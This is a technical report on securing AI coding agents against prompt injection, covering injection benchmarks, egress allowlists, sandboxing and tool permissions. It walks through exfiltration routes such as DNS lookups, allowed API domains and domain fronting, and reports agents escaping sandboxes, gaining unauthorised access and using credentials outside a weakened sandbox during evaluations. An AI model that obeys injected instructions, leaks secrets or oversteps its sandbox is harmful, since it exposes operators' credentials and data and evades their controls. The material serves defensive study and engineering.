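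Training a model on more past attacks doesn't always help, though training seems more promising than rewording the model's prompt. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks made agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack in many wordings.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing budgets to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, so their percentages don't predict how often someone will hijack the company's reviewer. The models have also improved a great deal since. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that single attempts against an Anthropic model from late 2025 succeeded 4.7% of the time, and that attackers succeeded within 100 attempts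 63% of the time. For the later Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports success rates of about 0.1% for single attempts and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark.

Claude models did so well on that benchmark that Anthropic replaced it. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic developed the new test with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, and it has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5's 0.2% can't be compared with Opus 4.7's 0.1% because the two figures come from different tests.

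On the same test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic helped to build the test and published the comparison, so independent replication would be useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, has also improved, which matters because companies often give routine work to cheaper models.

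OpenAI's newest figures show 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If these are the shares of attacks that failed, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded, compared with one direct attack in 10,000. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same weakness in OpenAI's previous generation. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads contributors' text all day.

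A single model can also score very differently in different settings. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. For Opus 4.8, the attack success rate was 0.5% on the shared benchmark and 7.03% in a coding environment where the attacks came from Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool. VentureBeat also reports that Anthropic's safeguards reduced the 7.03% rate to 2.09%. To know the risk for its own reviewer, a company would have to test that reviewer with the tools and standing instructions it uses.

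Opus 5 did best in a test of browser agents, where attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what such agents encounter, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be about 2%. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security, claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio.

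### Why 100 attempts are not 100 separate chances

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For Opus 4.7, with p = 0.001 and n = 100, that gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, but Anthropic measured 5 to 6%. The formula also overestimates the measured rate for other models.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
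|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.7, Agent Red Teaming | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

Rounding could explain the gap for Opus 4.7, since a true rate of 0.05% would give 4.9%, but it can't explain the gaps for the other models. A likelier cause is that some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Suppose the attack never works in 93 of 100 scenarios and works once in 70 attempts in the other seven. The average over all attempts is 0.1%. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attack has worked at least once in about three-quarters of the seven weak scenarios, but the extra attempts have added nothing in the other 93,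 so the total is 5.3%.

Repetition has a similar effect. If an attacker's 100 texts are variants of one idea, as Zorz suggests large collections may be, a model that resists one will probably resist most of the others. Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one. The measured rates combine all these effects, so nobody can calculate the risk after 1,000 attempts from the rate for one.

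Attackers can also target many companies at once. If someone sends a text with a 0.1% chance of success to 1,000 companies, it will succeed once on average. Few attackers seem to be trying so far, judging by Nakibly and Babo's search of GitHub. But Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, still puts prompt injection first on its list for language models.

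David C recommends logging tool calls and watching for ones that fail, because an attacker will probably need to refine the attack and the failed attempts can warn the defender. This works if the attacker refines it on the company's own agent. But an attacker who can use the same commercial model may do most of the refining elsewhere, and then the company sees only the finished version.

### When the user supplies the instruction

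Many products add a classifier, a separate and often smaller model that inspects text for signs of an attack. In Claude Code and Cowork, a classifier can check what a tool returns before the main model reads it. Anthropic prefers this to searching the logs later, because the log of a successful theft shows only an authorised request. Web pages and test logs rarely need to contain instructions addressed to the agent, so the classifier can treat any such instruction as suspicious.

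Anthropic's phishing exercise, which succeeded in 24 of 25 runs, offered no such clue because the request came in as the employee's own. Anthropic's defences in the model check whether an action fits what the user wants, and this action fitted what the user had typed. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

The 25 runs repeated a single prompt, so the result is weak evidence about other phishing prompts, and it doesn't account for the chance that an employee refuses to paste one. Still, it's hard to see what rule a classifier could have applied. Flagging every prompt that mentions both credentials and an outside server would also flag a developer's request to publish a website to the company's cloud account, which needs both. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked, either keeping the credentials file out of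 the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing request whatever its purpose.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in Slack, the company's chat system. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the team added a distinctive string to the thread to help it notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### An injected theft, one system call at a time

Suppose the pull request's description causes the reviewing agent to run a command that sends the agent's token to a stranger's server. The harness starts the command as a process, which needs four system calls beyond routine setup.

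| System call | What the kernel checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open the file that holds the token | Whether this account may read the file | Allowed, since the agent's processes can read the token |
| Read the file | Whether the process opened it for reading | Allowed |
| Connect to the stranger's server | Whether any rule forbids the connection | Allowed, since the network is open |
| Send the contents | Whether the connection is open | Allowed |

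Unlike Copy Fail, which made a kernel break its own rules, prompt injection works even when the kernel applies its rules correctly at each step. Moving the process into gVisor or a microVM means a different kernel handles its system calls. But if the process still has access to the token file and the network connection, that kernel makes the same checks with the same results, and the data leaves over the connection like any other traffic.

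A kernel can't identify theft just by seeing a program read a secret file and then open an outgoing connection, because ordinary work routinely produces the same pattern. When a developer uploads code to GitHub, a program reads a stored credential and sends it to GitHub's server, and a test that uses a database may read a password and connect in the same way. The theft differs only in where the data goes, so stopping it requires either a rule limiting where data can be sent or keeping the secret out of the agent's environment. An operator can do either with or without a separate kernel.

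Some data thefts by prompt injection never reach the sandbox's kernel. In Noma Security's demonstration, the GitHub agent posted private data as a public comment, which was a normal use of its comment tool. The harness in the example also posts comments through GitHub's service, and a microVM around the tests would not handle that request. Cross notes that the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and email, could let an injection extract data without the user doing anything.

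### Red Hat's test

In July 2026, Red Hat published a test that ran both kinds of attack against both kinds of protection. Red Hat set up three copies of the coding agent OpenCode on one cluster, each using the model Gemma4-31b and the same container image. The first copy ran in a Kata virtual machine with no limits on outgoing traffic. The second ran on the host's kernel in NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox, which applied Landlock and seccomp rules and sent traffic through a proxy that allowed connections only to the server running the model. The third ran in OpenShell inside a Kata virtual machine.

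Red Hat adapted its injection from an attack on automated code review that Microsoft had described in June. A harmless-looking patch came with a message containing false "test instructions" for the reviewing agent. The instructions were to collect the environment variables of the agent's process, which included keys, and send them to a supposed compliance dashboard. Red Hat ran a server at the dashboard's address to record the data it received.

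The other attack was a mild version of Copy Fail that tried to change a harmless marker file. Red Hat then started a new container from the same image on the same machine and checked its copy of the file to see whether the change had crossed between containers. Red Hat cleared the host's page cache between runs so that one run couldn't affect the next.

| Attack | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
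|---|---|---|---|
| Injected theft | The data arrived at the attacker's server | The proxy refused the request | The proxy refused the request |
| Copy Fail | The file stayed intact | The change appeared in the new container | The file stayed intact |

The Kata virtual machine did not stop the theft because the command was an ordinary network request. OpenShell did not stop Copy Fail because its rules rely on the kernel, and the flaw was in the kernel. In the virtual machine, the exploit didn't change the guest's own copy of the file. Red Hat attributes this to the way Kata shares files with the guest, which gave the exploit no suitable target. The result depended on that file-sharing method as well as on the separate kernel, although Red Hat argues the host would have stayed safe in any case.

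Red Hat's team bypassed the model and directly ran the command that the false instructions would have led the agent to run. This is a reasonable way to test a boundary, but it doesn't show how often Gemma would have obeyed. The chance of a leak is the probability that the model follows the injection multiplied by the probability that the environment then lets the data out. Red Hat measured only the second probability, which was 1 for Kata alone and 0 for the two setups with OpenShell. If the company's model followed one injection in 1,000, the chance of a leak from a Kata virtual machine with an open network would still be one in 1,000.

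Red Hat reports one result for each combination and no repeated runs. That matters less than usual for these two attacks, because the proxy followed a fixed rule and the exploit worked every time on a vulnerable kernel. The choice of attacks is a bigger limitation, because Copy Fail needs an unpatched kernel and Red Hat had released its first fix more than eleven weeks before it published the test. The proxy test was also easy, because only one destination was permitted. The company's reviewer needs GitHub and probably a package library as well, and Red Hat didn't try to send data out through a permitted destination. Red Hat sells the Kata-based product, OpenShift sandboxed containers, and recommends using it with OpenShell.

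### Policy first or isolation first

Sandbox builders disagree about which of these protections should come first. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) argues for rules on an ordinary process, and presents a light sandbox that confines agents' code with Linux features that need no administrator rights. Wang, who works for Multikernel Technologies, and Zheng argue that containers and microVMs are poorly suited to short commands on a developer's machine because they need extra privileges, take time to start, and leave the operator with images to manage.

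The PocketOS deletion, the GitHub leak that Noma demonstrated and the phishing exercise all support putting rules first, because they consisted of permitted actions and none needed a kernel flaw. The objection about startup time is weaker, though, now that microVMs boot so quickly.

*The Sandboxing Manifesto* disagrees, saying that anything which relies on the host's kernel isn't a sandbox. This rules out containers, seccomp and even user-space kernels such as gVisor. It cites a benchmark by the company Edera in which AI agents escaped Docker in roughly half of 18 scenarios. The definition has some merit as a test for running hostile code, although Anthropic's deployment guide rates gVisor as highly as virtual machines. But it leaves out too much to define safety for an agent. Red Hat's Kata setup had the hardware boundary that the manifesto requires, and the attacker still got the keys.

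Part of the disagreement is about whether agents look for ways out of their sandboxes. If they only make mistakes or follow injected text, rules about files and destinations cover most of the risk. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* gives reason to doubt that agents are limited to these failures. It describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet during a security test and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It also reports that OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

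Newer models seem less inclined to do this. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often that it was being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Because the sandbox was weakened, the test measures whether a model will use an opening and gives little evidence about whether it could break a sound boundary.

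The better order depends on what the agent runs. An agent that only reads pull requests and writes comments gains little from a virtual machine, so rules should come first. The company's reviewer also runs contributors' tests, which can attack the kernel without involving the model, so it needs both the rules and a virtual machine.

Where the traffic rules run also matters. Red Hat points out that OpenShell's proxy shared a kernel with the agent's code, so an exploit like Copy Fail could in principle have altered the proxy. Putting OpenShell inside a virtual machine protects the host from this. But if the proxy runs in the same virtual machine as the tests, an exploit of the guest kernel could still switch it off and open the network without escaping the virtual machine. Running the traffic rules outside the virtual machine avoids this problem.

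### What "fully isolated" meant

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) announced a sandbox for Claude Code and claimed that with it "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". This does not contradict Red Hat's finding that a virtual machine did nothing against an injected theft, because the two companies were describing different boundaries. Anthropic's sandbox used bubblewrap to limit file and network access, while commands still ran on the host's kernel. In Red Hat's terms, it resembled OpenShell, and it would probably have stopped the same theft unless the attacker's server was on the list of permitted servers.

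Anthropic explained at the time that the sandbox needed both limits because a hijacked agent could send out private keys without the network limit, and could change something that let it escape the sandbox and reach the network without the file limit. The sandbox lets the agent read files by default, so its protection against key theft depends heavily on the network limit.

"Fully" was an overstatement, even for those boundaries. The sandbox covered only the shell tool, and an injection can do harm through other tools or inside the permitted folder, for instance by adding a flaw to the code the agent is editing. The proxy also asked the user about each new domain, so part of the network limit depended on a person who might click without reading. Anthropic later wrote that a persuasive injection or an approval from a tired user could lead Claude Code to run a command outside the sandbox. In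 Cowork, files left through a domain that the network rules were right to allow.

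## Egress restriction: limiting where data can go

In the pull-request example, an injected command can send the agent's token to a stranger because any process on the company's server can connect to any address. Egress restriction limits which outside destinations the agent's environment can send data to. Most designs are default-deny, meaning the software blocks every destination that the operator hasn't put on an allowlist. In Red Hat's test, the proxy that blocked the theft had only one destination on its allowlist.

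### One request through a default-deny design

Suppose the project's tests need a package, and an installer requests it from a package registry on the company's allowlist.

The installer has no direct route to the registry. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox runs commands in a network namespace with no connection to the machine's network, according to Anthropic's documentation. An operator can get the same effect by starting a container without a network, or by giving a microVM no external network interface. In each case the only way out is a local channel to a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. The proxy runs outside the agent's environment, so code inside can't simply switch it off.

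The installer finds the proxy through environment variables, which are settings a program inherits when it starts, and sends it the name of the host it needs to reach. Most download tools follow these variables, but Anthropic warns that some programs don't, including the standard fetch function of Node.js in its default setup. Because the environment has no direct route out, such programs fail even if their destination is on the allowlist, which is annoying but safe. If the environment still had an ordinary network connection, they would connect directly and bypass the allowlist, and so would any hostile program. GitHub's *Security Architecture*, which documents a firewall for agents, describes another solution, in which network rules redirect web traffic to the proxy even if a program tries to avoid it.

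The proxy compares the hostname with the allowlist. If the name is allowed, the proxy looks up its numerical address through DNS, the internet's directory of names. Claude Code's proxy then refuses names that lead only to local addresses. One of these is the address where programs on a rented cloud machine can request information about the machine, often including its credentials. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so it can reach such services even though the code inside can't. Without this second check, whoever controls the DNS records of a permitted domain could point the name at a local service and turn the proxy into a confused deputy. Claude Code added the check in version 2.1.284, and it still lets permitted names lead to a company's private network, because many intranet servers are there.

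Finally, the proxy connects to the registry, passes data in both directions and logs the connection. Refused connections are worth logging too. When the firewall for GitHub's Copilot agents blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. A maintainer who sees that a contributor's test tried to contact an unknown server has good reason to re-examine the test.

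Claude Code normally asks the user before connecting to a host that is not on the allowlist. In its auto mode, the model names the hosts that a command needs, and a classifier reviews them together with the command. In the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code allows the connection unless the operator has made the allowlist strict. After a refusal, the model may also try to rerun the command outside the sandbox. The company's reviewer runs unattended, so the company would need to make the allowlist strict and turn off these retries. Otherwise the allowlist may depend on a model's judgement or have no effect.

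### What the proxy can see

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption used for addresses that begin with "https". A proxy that doesn't decrypt this traffic can detect which host a program contacts, when, and roughly how much data it sends, but not the page, the account or the contents. GitHub Next's *Security Architecture* describes a proxy that reads the hostname from the unencrypted opening messages of the TLS connection.

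The program inside the sandbox supplies that hostname, which may be false. Anthropic warns about domain fronting, in which the visible hostname is a permitted one but the encrypted request is for another site on the same hosting network. Whether this works depends on the hosting company, and the proxy can't detect it without decrypting the traffic.

To inspect an encrypted request, the proxy has to impersonate the destination. It presents the installer with a certificate it has issued in the registry's name, decrypts the request, checks it, and encrypts it again for the real registry. The installer would normally reject such a certificate as a forgery, so the operator has to add the proxy's certificate authority to the trust store, the list of authorities whose certificates a program accepts.

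| | Without decryption | With decryption |
|---|---|---|
| What the proxy checks | The hostname that the program gives | The whole request, including its path and credential |
| A rule it can enforce | Connect only to this host | Only download, only from this folder, only with this token |
| What the log can show | Host, time and amount of data | Also the full address and the contents |
| Work in the agent's environment | Sending traffic to the proxy | The same, plus a certificate in every trust store |

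The last row accounts for much of the work and risk. A single machine can have several trust stores, because some programming languages and applications keep their own. The operator has to update them all in every new container image, and replace the certificate before it expires. Even then, programs that accept only one particular certificate for their server will fail. The proxy also becomes a valuable target, because it handles every password and token in readable form, and anyone who steals its private key can impersonate any website to the machines that trust the proxy's certificate.

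Decrypting traffic makes finer rules possible, but a company still has to write them. Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic so that the proxy can insert secrets the agent never holds, and Anthropic notes that this setting doesn't add content filtering. A company can also limit the overhead by decrypting traffic to only a few hosts and allowing or blocking the rest by hostname. Decryption is worthwhile for hosts where many people have accounts.

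### What an allowlist stops

An allowlist stops an injected agent from sending stolen data to an attacker, provided that the attacker needs their own server to receive it. The model may still obey the injection and the process may still read the token, but the connection to the attacker's server fails. An allowlist would also have stopped the theft in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

Egress restriction cuts malicious code off from the attacker. Much malicious software begins as a small program that downloads the rest, waits for commands or gives the attacker a live connection to the machine. In NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, the company's red team, which attacks NVIDIA's own systems to find weaknesses, reports that it couldn't open a direct connection when the agent had tight network limits. The team had to work through the agent itself, steering the conversation, getting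 past output filters and restarting sessions when the agent began to refuse. This made the attacks slower and less reliable, though NVIDIA gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

An allowlist does little to prevent harm that needs no outside contact. A contributor's test can still delete files or attack the kernel, and a hijacked reviewer can still praise a bad change. An allowlist also can't prevent damage inside a permitted service. In the PocketOS case, a list without Railway would have blocked the deletion. But an agent that manages servers at Railway needs that entry, and the request to delete a volume goes to the same service as its ordinary requests.

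The protection also covers only traffic that passes through the proxy. In Claude Code, the built-in web-fetching tool and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's network rules don't apply to them. GitHub's firewall for Copilot covers processes that the agent starts with its shell tool, but not MCP servers or the setup steps that an operator configures to run first. If the company installed a contributor's dependencies in such a setup step, a malicious install script would run with unrestricted network access. Putting the whole agent, with all its tools, behind one network boundary avoids this.

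### The upload that Cowork's allowlist permitted

Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine and restricts its traffic to a short list of domains. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how data could still leave. Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title, dates the disclosure to 14 January, which according to PromptArmor was two days after Cowork's release. PromptArmor says that the researcher Johann Rehberger had found the underlying flaw earlier, in Anthropic's chat product, and that Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it.

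In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and a file from elsewhere that contained hidden instructions. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded a loan estimate to Anthropic's file storage service with the attacker's access key, which put the document in the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork never asked the user for approval. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku for this demonstration and got a similar result with Opus 4.5 in a second one. Newer models resist injection better, but the path out of the virtual machine didn't depend on the model.

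The allowlist had to include Anthropic's API, since Cowork can't work without it. The proxy let the request through because its destination was on the list. Anthropic writes that it had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but that "capability grant" describes it better. Each entry grants access to every function that anyone can reach at that domain.

Allowlisting a domain does not restrict which of its functions an agent uses or which account it uses. Anthropic's API address, for example, accepts file uploads as well as questions for the model, and it serves every Anthropic customer, including the attacker. Code-hosting sites, cloud storage and package registries also accept data from anyone with an account, which an attacker can usually open in minutes.

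Anthropic's fix is a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine. It rejects requests that use the attacker's key. A hijacked agent could perhaps still upload a file, but only with the user's own session, so the file wouldn't reach the attacker's account. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. These checks require decrypting the traffic, because the key travels inside the encrypted part of the request.

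The location of this proxy is less satisfactory. Anthropic put it in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. That is a good reason not to put the check on the servers, but a proxy on the user's own computer, just outside the virtual machine, could also identify which session a request came from. Code that gains root in the virtual machine would have a harder time reaching the proxy there.

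### When the restriction itself fails

Docker Sandboxes runs agents in microVMs and applies an allowlist to their web traffic. MITRE's vulnerability record *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) states that the allowlist did not apply to DNS lookups. The sandbox's name server forwarded every query, even for names not on the list.

A DNS lookup can carry data because a query for a name in someone's domain normally ends at a name server that the domain's owner controls, and the owner can read the name. An access token is short enough to fit in such a name, so code in the sandbox could leak secrets without opening a web connection. The flaw affected versions from 0.13.0 until the fix in 0.33.0, and Docker rated its severity medium, at 5.7 out of 10. When the record appeared in June 2026, the US agency CISA listed no known exploitation.

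Restricting which DNS servers a sandbox may use is only a partial remedy. The simplified rules in GitHub's documentation allow lookups through two of Google's public servers, so code can't query an attacker's server directly. But Google's servers would still forward a query for a name in the attacker's domain unless another layer filtered names first. Claude Code's approach is safer because code in the sandbox has no route to a DNS server, and the proxy looks up a name only after confirming that it is on the allowlist.

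A second Docker flaw shows why one test at installation isn't enough. According to CVELogic's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026), Docker Sandboxes blocked ICMP, the protocol behind the "ping" command, when it created a sandbox's network, but didn't restore the block after Docker restarted. An operator who tested the block before a restart would have found it working.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another failure. Before version 0.0.16, Anthropic's sandbox runtime, the open-source package on which it builds Claude Code's sandbox, didn't properly enforce its network limits if the policy contained no allowed domains. An operator who wanted to block all network access would naturally leave the list empty, and sandboxed code might then be able to connect to the outside. The record rates the flaw 1.8 out of 10, which seems too low for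 a company that runs untrusted code alongside its secrets.

An operator can catch such failures by trying, from inside the sandbox, to connect to an unlisted site, look up an unlisted domain name, and send a message over another protocol. The operator needs to repeat these tests after updates and restarts, and to run them with an empty allowlist as well as one with entries.

Anthropic's custom proxy failed where standard isolation held, and Anthropic concludes that the weakest layer is the one a company builds itself. The three flaws in the official records fit this well, since all of them were in newer network code around established isolation tools. The Cowork case fits less well, because the proxy applied its list of allowed domains correctly, and a widely used proxy with the same list would also have let the upload through. Choosing mature software reduces bugs in the check, but the operator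 still has to decide what each entry should permit.

### Channels that stay open

Some routes, most obviously the agent's own replies, have to stay open for the agent to be useful. NVIDIA's red team tested chat-based agents and gradually got agents to reveal secrets in the chat, even where network limits stopped direct data theft.

A coding agent can also leak data through comments and commits. In Noma's demonstration, GitHub's agent exposed private data in a public comment that it was allowed to post. Docker warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com makes all the user-generated content there a possible channel for leaks. Package registries exist to distribute files, so they can receive stolen files as well as supply packages. The model provider also receives everything in the agent's prompt, and Anthropic points out that a sandbox doesn't change this.

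These routes carry legitimate work, so the remaining option is to check what goes through them. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how its Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents on repositories, stages and vets an agent's proposed writes. It restricts which write operations the agent can call and how many, removes secrets from the output, moderates the text and logs everything. Secret removal should work well on tokens, which often have a recognisable format. It will be less reliable if an injected agent has rewritten the secret in another form, and pattern matching would miss a paragraph that describes a company's unreleased product.

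### An allowlist for the reviewing agent

GitHub's default allowlist for Copilot, which also reviews code, is a typical example. Besides the hosts that Copilot needs to work with GitHub, it permits common sources of operating-system packages and container images, the package registries of 12 programming languages, certificate authorities, and download sites for web browsers. That list has to suit almost any project, whereas the company has only one project and can manage with four entries.

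The harness and the tests should have separate lists. The harness needs to reach the model and GitHub, while the tests need only packages. The tests in the example can read the agent's token, so if they shared the harness's list, a malicious test could use the token at GitHub immediately, without needing the model or the attacker's own server. The company can serve packages from a mirror, an internal copy of the ones it uses, and leave the public registry off both lists.

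| Entry | Who may use it | What it still permits | A narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model provider's API | Harness | Sending the provider anything the agent has read; storing data in another customer's account, if the service accepts uploads | Accept only the company's own key |
| api.github.com | Harness | Everything the agent's token allows, in all 40 repositories; with an attacker's token, posting data to the attacker's account | Accept only the agent's token, and only addresses that belong to this repository |
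| github.com, to download the code | Harness | Sending code to any repository for which the sender has a token | Accept only this repository's address, and only downloads |
| The company's package mirror | Tests | Downloading a malicious package that the mirror carries; publishing files, if the mirror allows it | Make the mirror read-only for the tests |

The first three narrower rules require the proxy to decrypt traffic, so the company has to manage certificates for the harness. The tests don't need decryption, because the company controls the mirror and can turn off publishing there. The mirror's entry also exposes the least of the four, which suits the tests because they are the code the company trusts least. The mirror should fetch new packages only after a person has approved them. If it fetched any package a test requested, the requested names could carry data out, much as DNS lookups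 can.

One route from the tests to the outside remains, because a malicious test can print the token in its output. The harness passes the test log to the model, which may quote the failing lines in its review comment even without a prompt injection. Everyone with access to the repository can read that comment, including the contractor or whoever is using a stolen account. Removing secrets from comments would probably catch a token in its usual form, but keeping the token away from the tests would close the route entirely.

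Even the narrowest destination rule for api.github.com lets the agent post comments and change files, because the addresses for these actions belong to the same repository and the agent's token permits both. The proxy could distinguish the requests by their exact address and type, but the company would then be restricting what the agent may do rather than where its data may go.

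## Tool permissioning: limiting what the agent can do

Tool permissioning means setting rules in the harness that allow, refuse or hold for approval each tool call the agent makes. The harness receives every call as a tool name with arguments before the call runs, so it can tell posting a comment from changing a file more easily than a proxy, which has to infer the action from a web address. Injected text may change which tool calls the model makes, but it doesn't change the rules. Anthropic notes that instructions in the prompt or in a project's instruction file affect what Claude tries to do, but only permission rules affect what Claude Code lets it do.

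### How the harness decides

When the model calls a tool in Claude Code, the harness checks the call against the rules that refuse calls, then the rules that require a person's approval, then the rules that allow calls. The first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. For example, if an operator refuses all commands for Amazon's cloud but allows the one that lists stored files, Claude Code still refuses that command.

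If no rule matches a call, what happens next depends on the session's mode. In manual mode, Claude Code runs commands from a built-in read-only set without asking and asks the user about the rest. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most of the remaining calls in the user's place. A rule can also block a whole tool, in which case Claude Code removes the tool from the model's context.

Docker's software for running agents checks rules in a different order, starting with refuse, then allow, then ask. Suppose an operator allows every command of git, which developers use to manage versions of their code, but wants to approve each "git push", which uploads changes. Claude Code would ask before pushing. Docker's software would reach the allow rule first and push without asking. An operator who copies rules from one product to the other therefore needs to test them again.

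The company's reviewer runs unattended, so there is nobody to answer a question. Its rules have to settle every call as allowed or refused.

### Narrow tools and the shell

Suppose the company gives its reviewer a tool that comments on the current pull request. The harness fills in the repository and pull request number, and the model supplies only the text. A hijacked model can't use this tool to comment elsewhere or change a file, because the tool has no argument for either. The harness can also limit the agent to one comment per review and search the text for secrets. But it can't verify that the review is honest, so an injected instruction could still make the model praise a bad change.

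A shell tool also has one main argument, but that argument can express any program. A rule can only check the text of the command, and Anthropic's documentation calls such rules fragile. A rule written to match downloads from GitHub misses the same download if an option comes before the address, if the address is stored in a variable, or if another address redirects to GitHub. The user then gets an extra prompt if the rule was meant to allow the download, but the command may run if the rule was meant to refuse it.

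Claude Code catches some of these variations. It splits a chain of commands into its parts, requires permission for each part, and refuses the whole chain if any part matches a refuse rule. In manual mode, it asks about commands it can't fully parse. But Anthropic warns that a refuse rule on a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program".

The larger problem, even with better matching, is that permission to run a harmless-looking command can be permission to run arbitrary code. Running the tests executes whatever the contributor wrote in them, and installing packages executes the packages' install scripts. An agent that may edit files and run tests can also write any program into a test and then run it.

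According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness sets aside rules that allow every shell command, script interpreters such as Python, or package manager commands that run scripts, because the classifier would otherwise never review the riskiest commands. Such rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow interpreters, which has much the same effect. It does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.

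Teaching slides from UT Austin distinguish what the agent can touch from when it must ask for approval, which a single permission prompt tends to merge. For a shell, only a sandbox can reliably limit what the agent can touch. The company can let the reviewer run tests without approval if they run in a microVM that has no token and can reach only the package mirror. Otherwise, a test could use the token to call GitHub directly and bypass the comment tool's rules.

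### How well people review tool calls

Rules that require approval depend on somebody reading the request. Anthropic found that users accepted roughly 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts, and a newer figure, from August 2026, is 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to read a plan more critically than a single command.

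Anthropic also tested reviewers directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked the command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

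| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose company's database is at stake. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product. These caveats apply less to the change within sessions, where testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The setting was equally artificial at both points, so the drop more likely happened because people stop reading the prompts.

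One remedy is to ask for approval less often. When Anthropic added the operating-system sandbox to Claude Code, approval prompts fell by 84%, because commands inside the sandbox could run without approval. Having fewer prompts should also make the remaining ones more effective, if people pay more attention to rare prompts than to constant ones.

### An automatic reviewer

A model can also review the agent's tool calls. In auto mode, Claude Code allows read-only tools and edits inside the project folder, and sends riskier calls to a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the harness removes the results of earlier calls, which could contain injected text, and the agent's explanations, which could mislead the classifier. A fast first stage flags suspicious calls, and a slower second stage reasons about them.

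In Anthropic's first published tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

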